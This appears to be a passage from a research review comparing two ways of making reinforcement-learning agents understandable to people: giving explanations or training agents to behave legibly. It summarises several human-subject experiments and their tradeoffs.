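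Researchers can learn more about whether explanations help by measuring both how often people follow an agent's advice and how often they make the right decision. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment in which an RL robot advised people on whether they needed protective gear at 45 locations. People followed its advice more often and made more correct decisions when it explained both its decision and what it had learned than when it explained only its decision or gave no explanation. The extra compliance was useful here, but it could have put people at risk if the robot had often been wrong.

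Here too, people's preferences can mislead developers. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, participants found explanations in ordinary language easier to use but predicted an RL agent's behaviour better from a decision tree. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people who have given an agent feedback may also assume that the next version is better and rely on it too much. Showing them where the old and new versions behave differently would at least give them specific changes to check.

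### Explaining an agent or training a readable one

Instead of explaining an agent, developers can train one whose behaviour is legible enough to need less explanation. Giving an agent rules that people can read doesn't guarantee this, since even a simple decision tree may produce baffling moves in the middle of a game.

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, trained agents to be legible. In their game, a person and an agent move around a grid and earn points if they reach matching goals, such as two stars, but they can't communicate. The researchers assumed that an observer updates their beliefs about the agent's goal after each move:

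P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × P(move 1 | goal) × P(move 2 | goal) × …

Suppose an observer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be heading for the star or the triangle. If the agent makes a move that 60% of players heading for the star would make, and 40% of those heading for the triangle, the observer's belief in the star rises to 60%. A less common move, which 45% of players heading for the star and 5% of those heading for the triangle would make, would instead raise it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. Yu and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for moves that made its true goal easier to infer, which encouraged moves like the second.

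In one study, 300 people saw short sequences of agents' moves and had to infer the agents' goals. They were right only 55–60% of the time with ordinary agents and significantly more often with agents trained for the bonus. The bonus worked best when the model of the observer was based on how people move rather than on the assumption that everyone takes the shortest route.

In a separate experiment, 400 people each played with one of five agents. The most successful agent had trained with a simulated partner that inferred its goal and responded. Clear moves could benefit this agent without a special bonus, because its partner acted on them. The main results cover points, not how people felt about the agents.

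*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) had 66 people play with three agents and asked how they felt about them. The agent trained to predict its partner's intention earned the highest scores and the best ratings in all six categories, including predictability. However, people may have liked it because it anticipated them, rather than because its own moves were easy to understand.

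The case for training agents to behave legibly is that people have nothing extra to read, which matters most for experts and in fast tasks. Legible behaviour also can't contradict what the agent does, as the spoken announcements in Overcooked did. Off-belief agents in Hanabi got good ratings without explaining anything. Training can also change behaviour that people understand but still dislike. With a message, the person in the passage might know that the agent is coming, but they would still have to back out.

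The case for explanations is that they don't change the agent's task performance and they work with agents already in use. Making an agent legible can make it worse at its task. *Explicable Policy Search* notes that earlier methods gave up some task performance to make agents behave as people expected. Training an agent to be legible also relies on a model of what people expect, which may be wrong for newcomers or people from a different background. Some information is also hard to convey through movement, such as why a robot is refusing a request or which lane a car drives badly in.

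Developers can combine expected behavior with explanations. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that weighs the disadvantages of behaving as a person expects against the effort of explaining unexpected behavior. Suppose a rescue robot's expected route takes two minutes longer than an unexpected one, and the person needs one minute to take in an explanation of the unexpected route. The explanation is worthwhile even for a single trip, and more so if the person remembers it for later trips. If the unexpected route saves only ten seconds and the robot will make just one trip, it should take the route the person expects.

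None of these experiments compared the two approaches directly. Researchers could give some people an ordinary agent with its predicted moves shown on the floor and others an agent that is trained to be legible but gives no explanations, then measure scores, frustration and whether people chose to play again. They would need to include both novices and experts, since the Minecraft results suggest that the better approach may differ between them.
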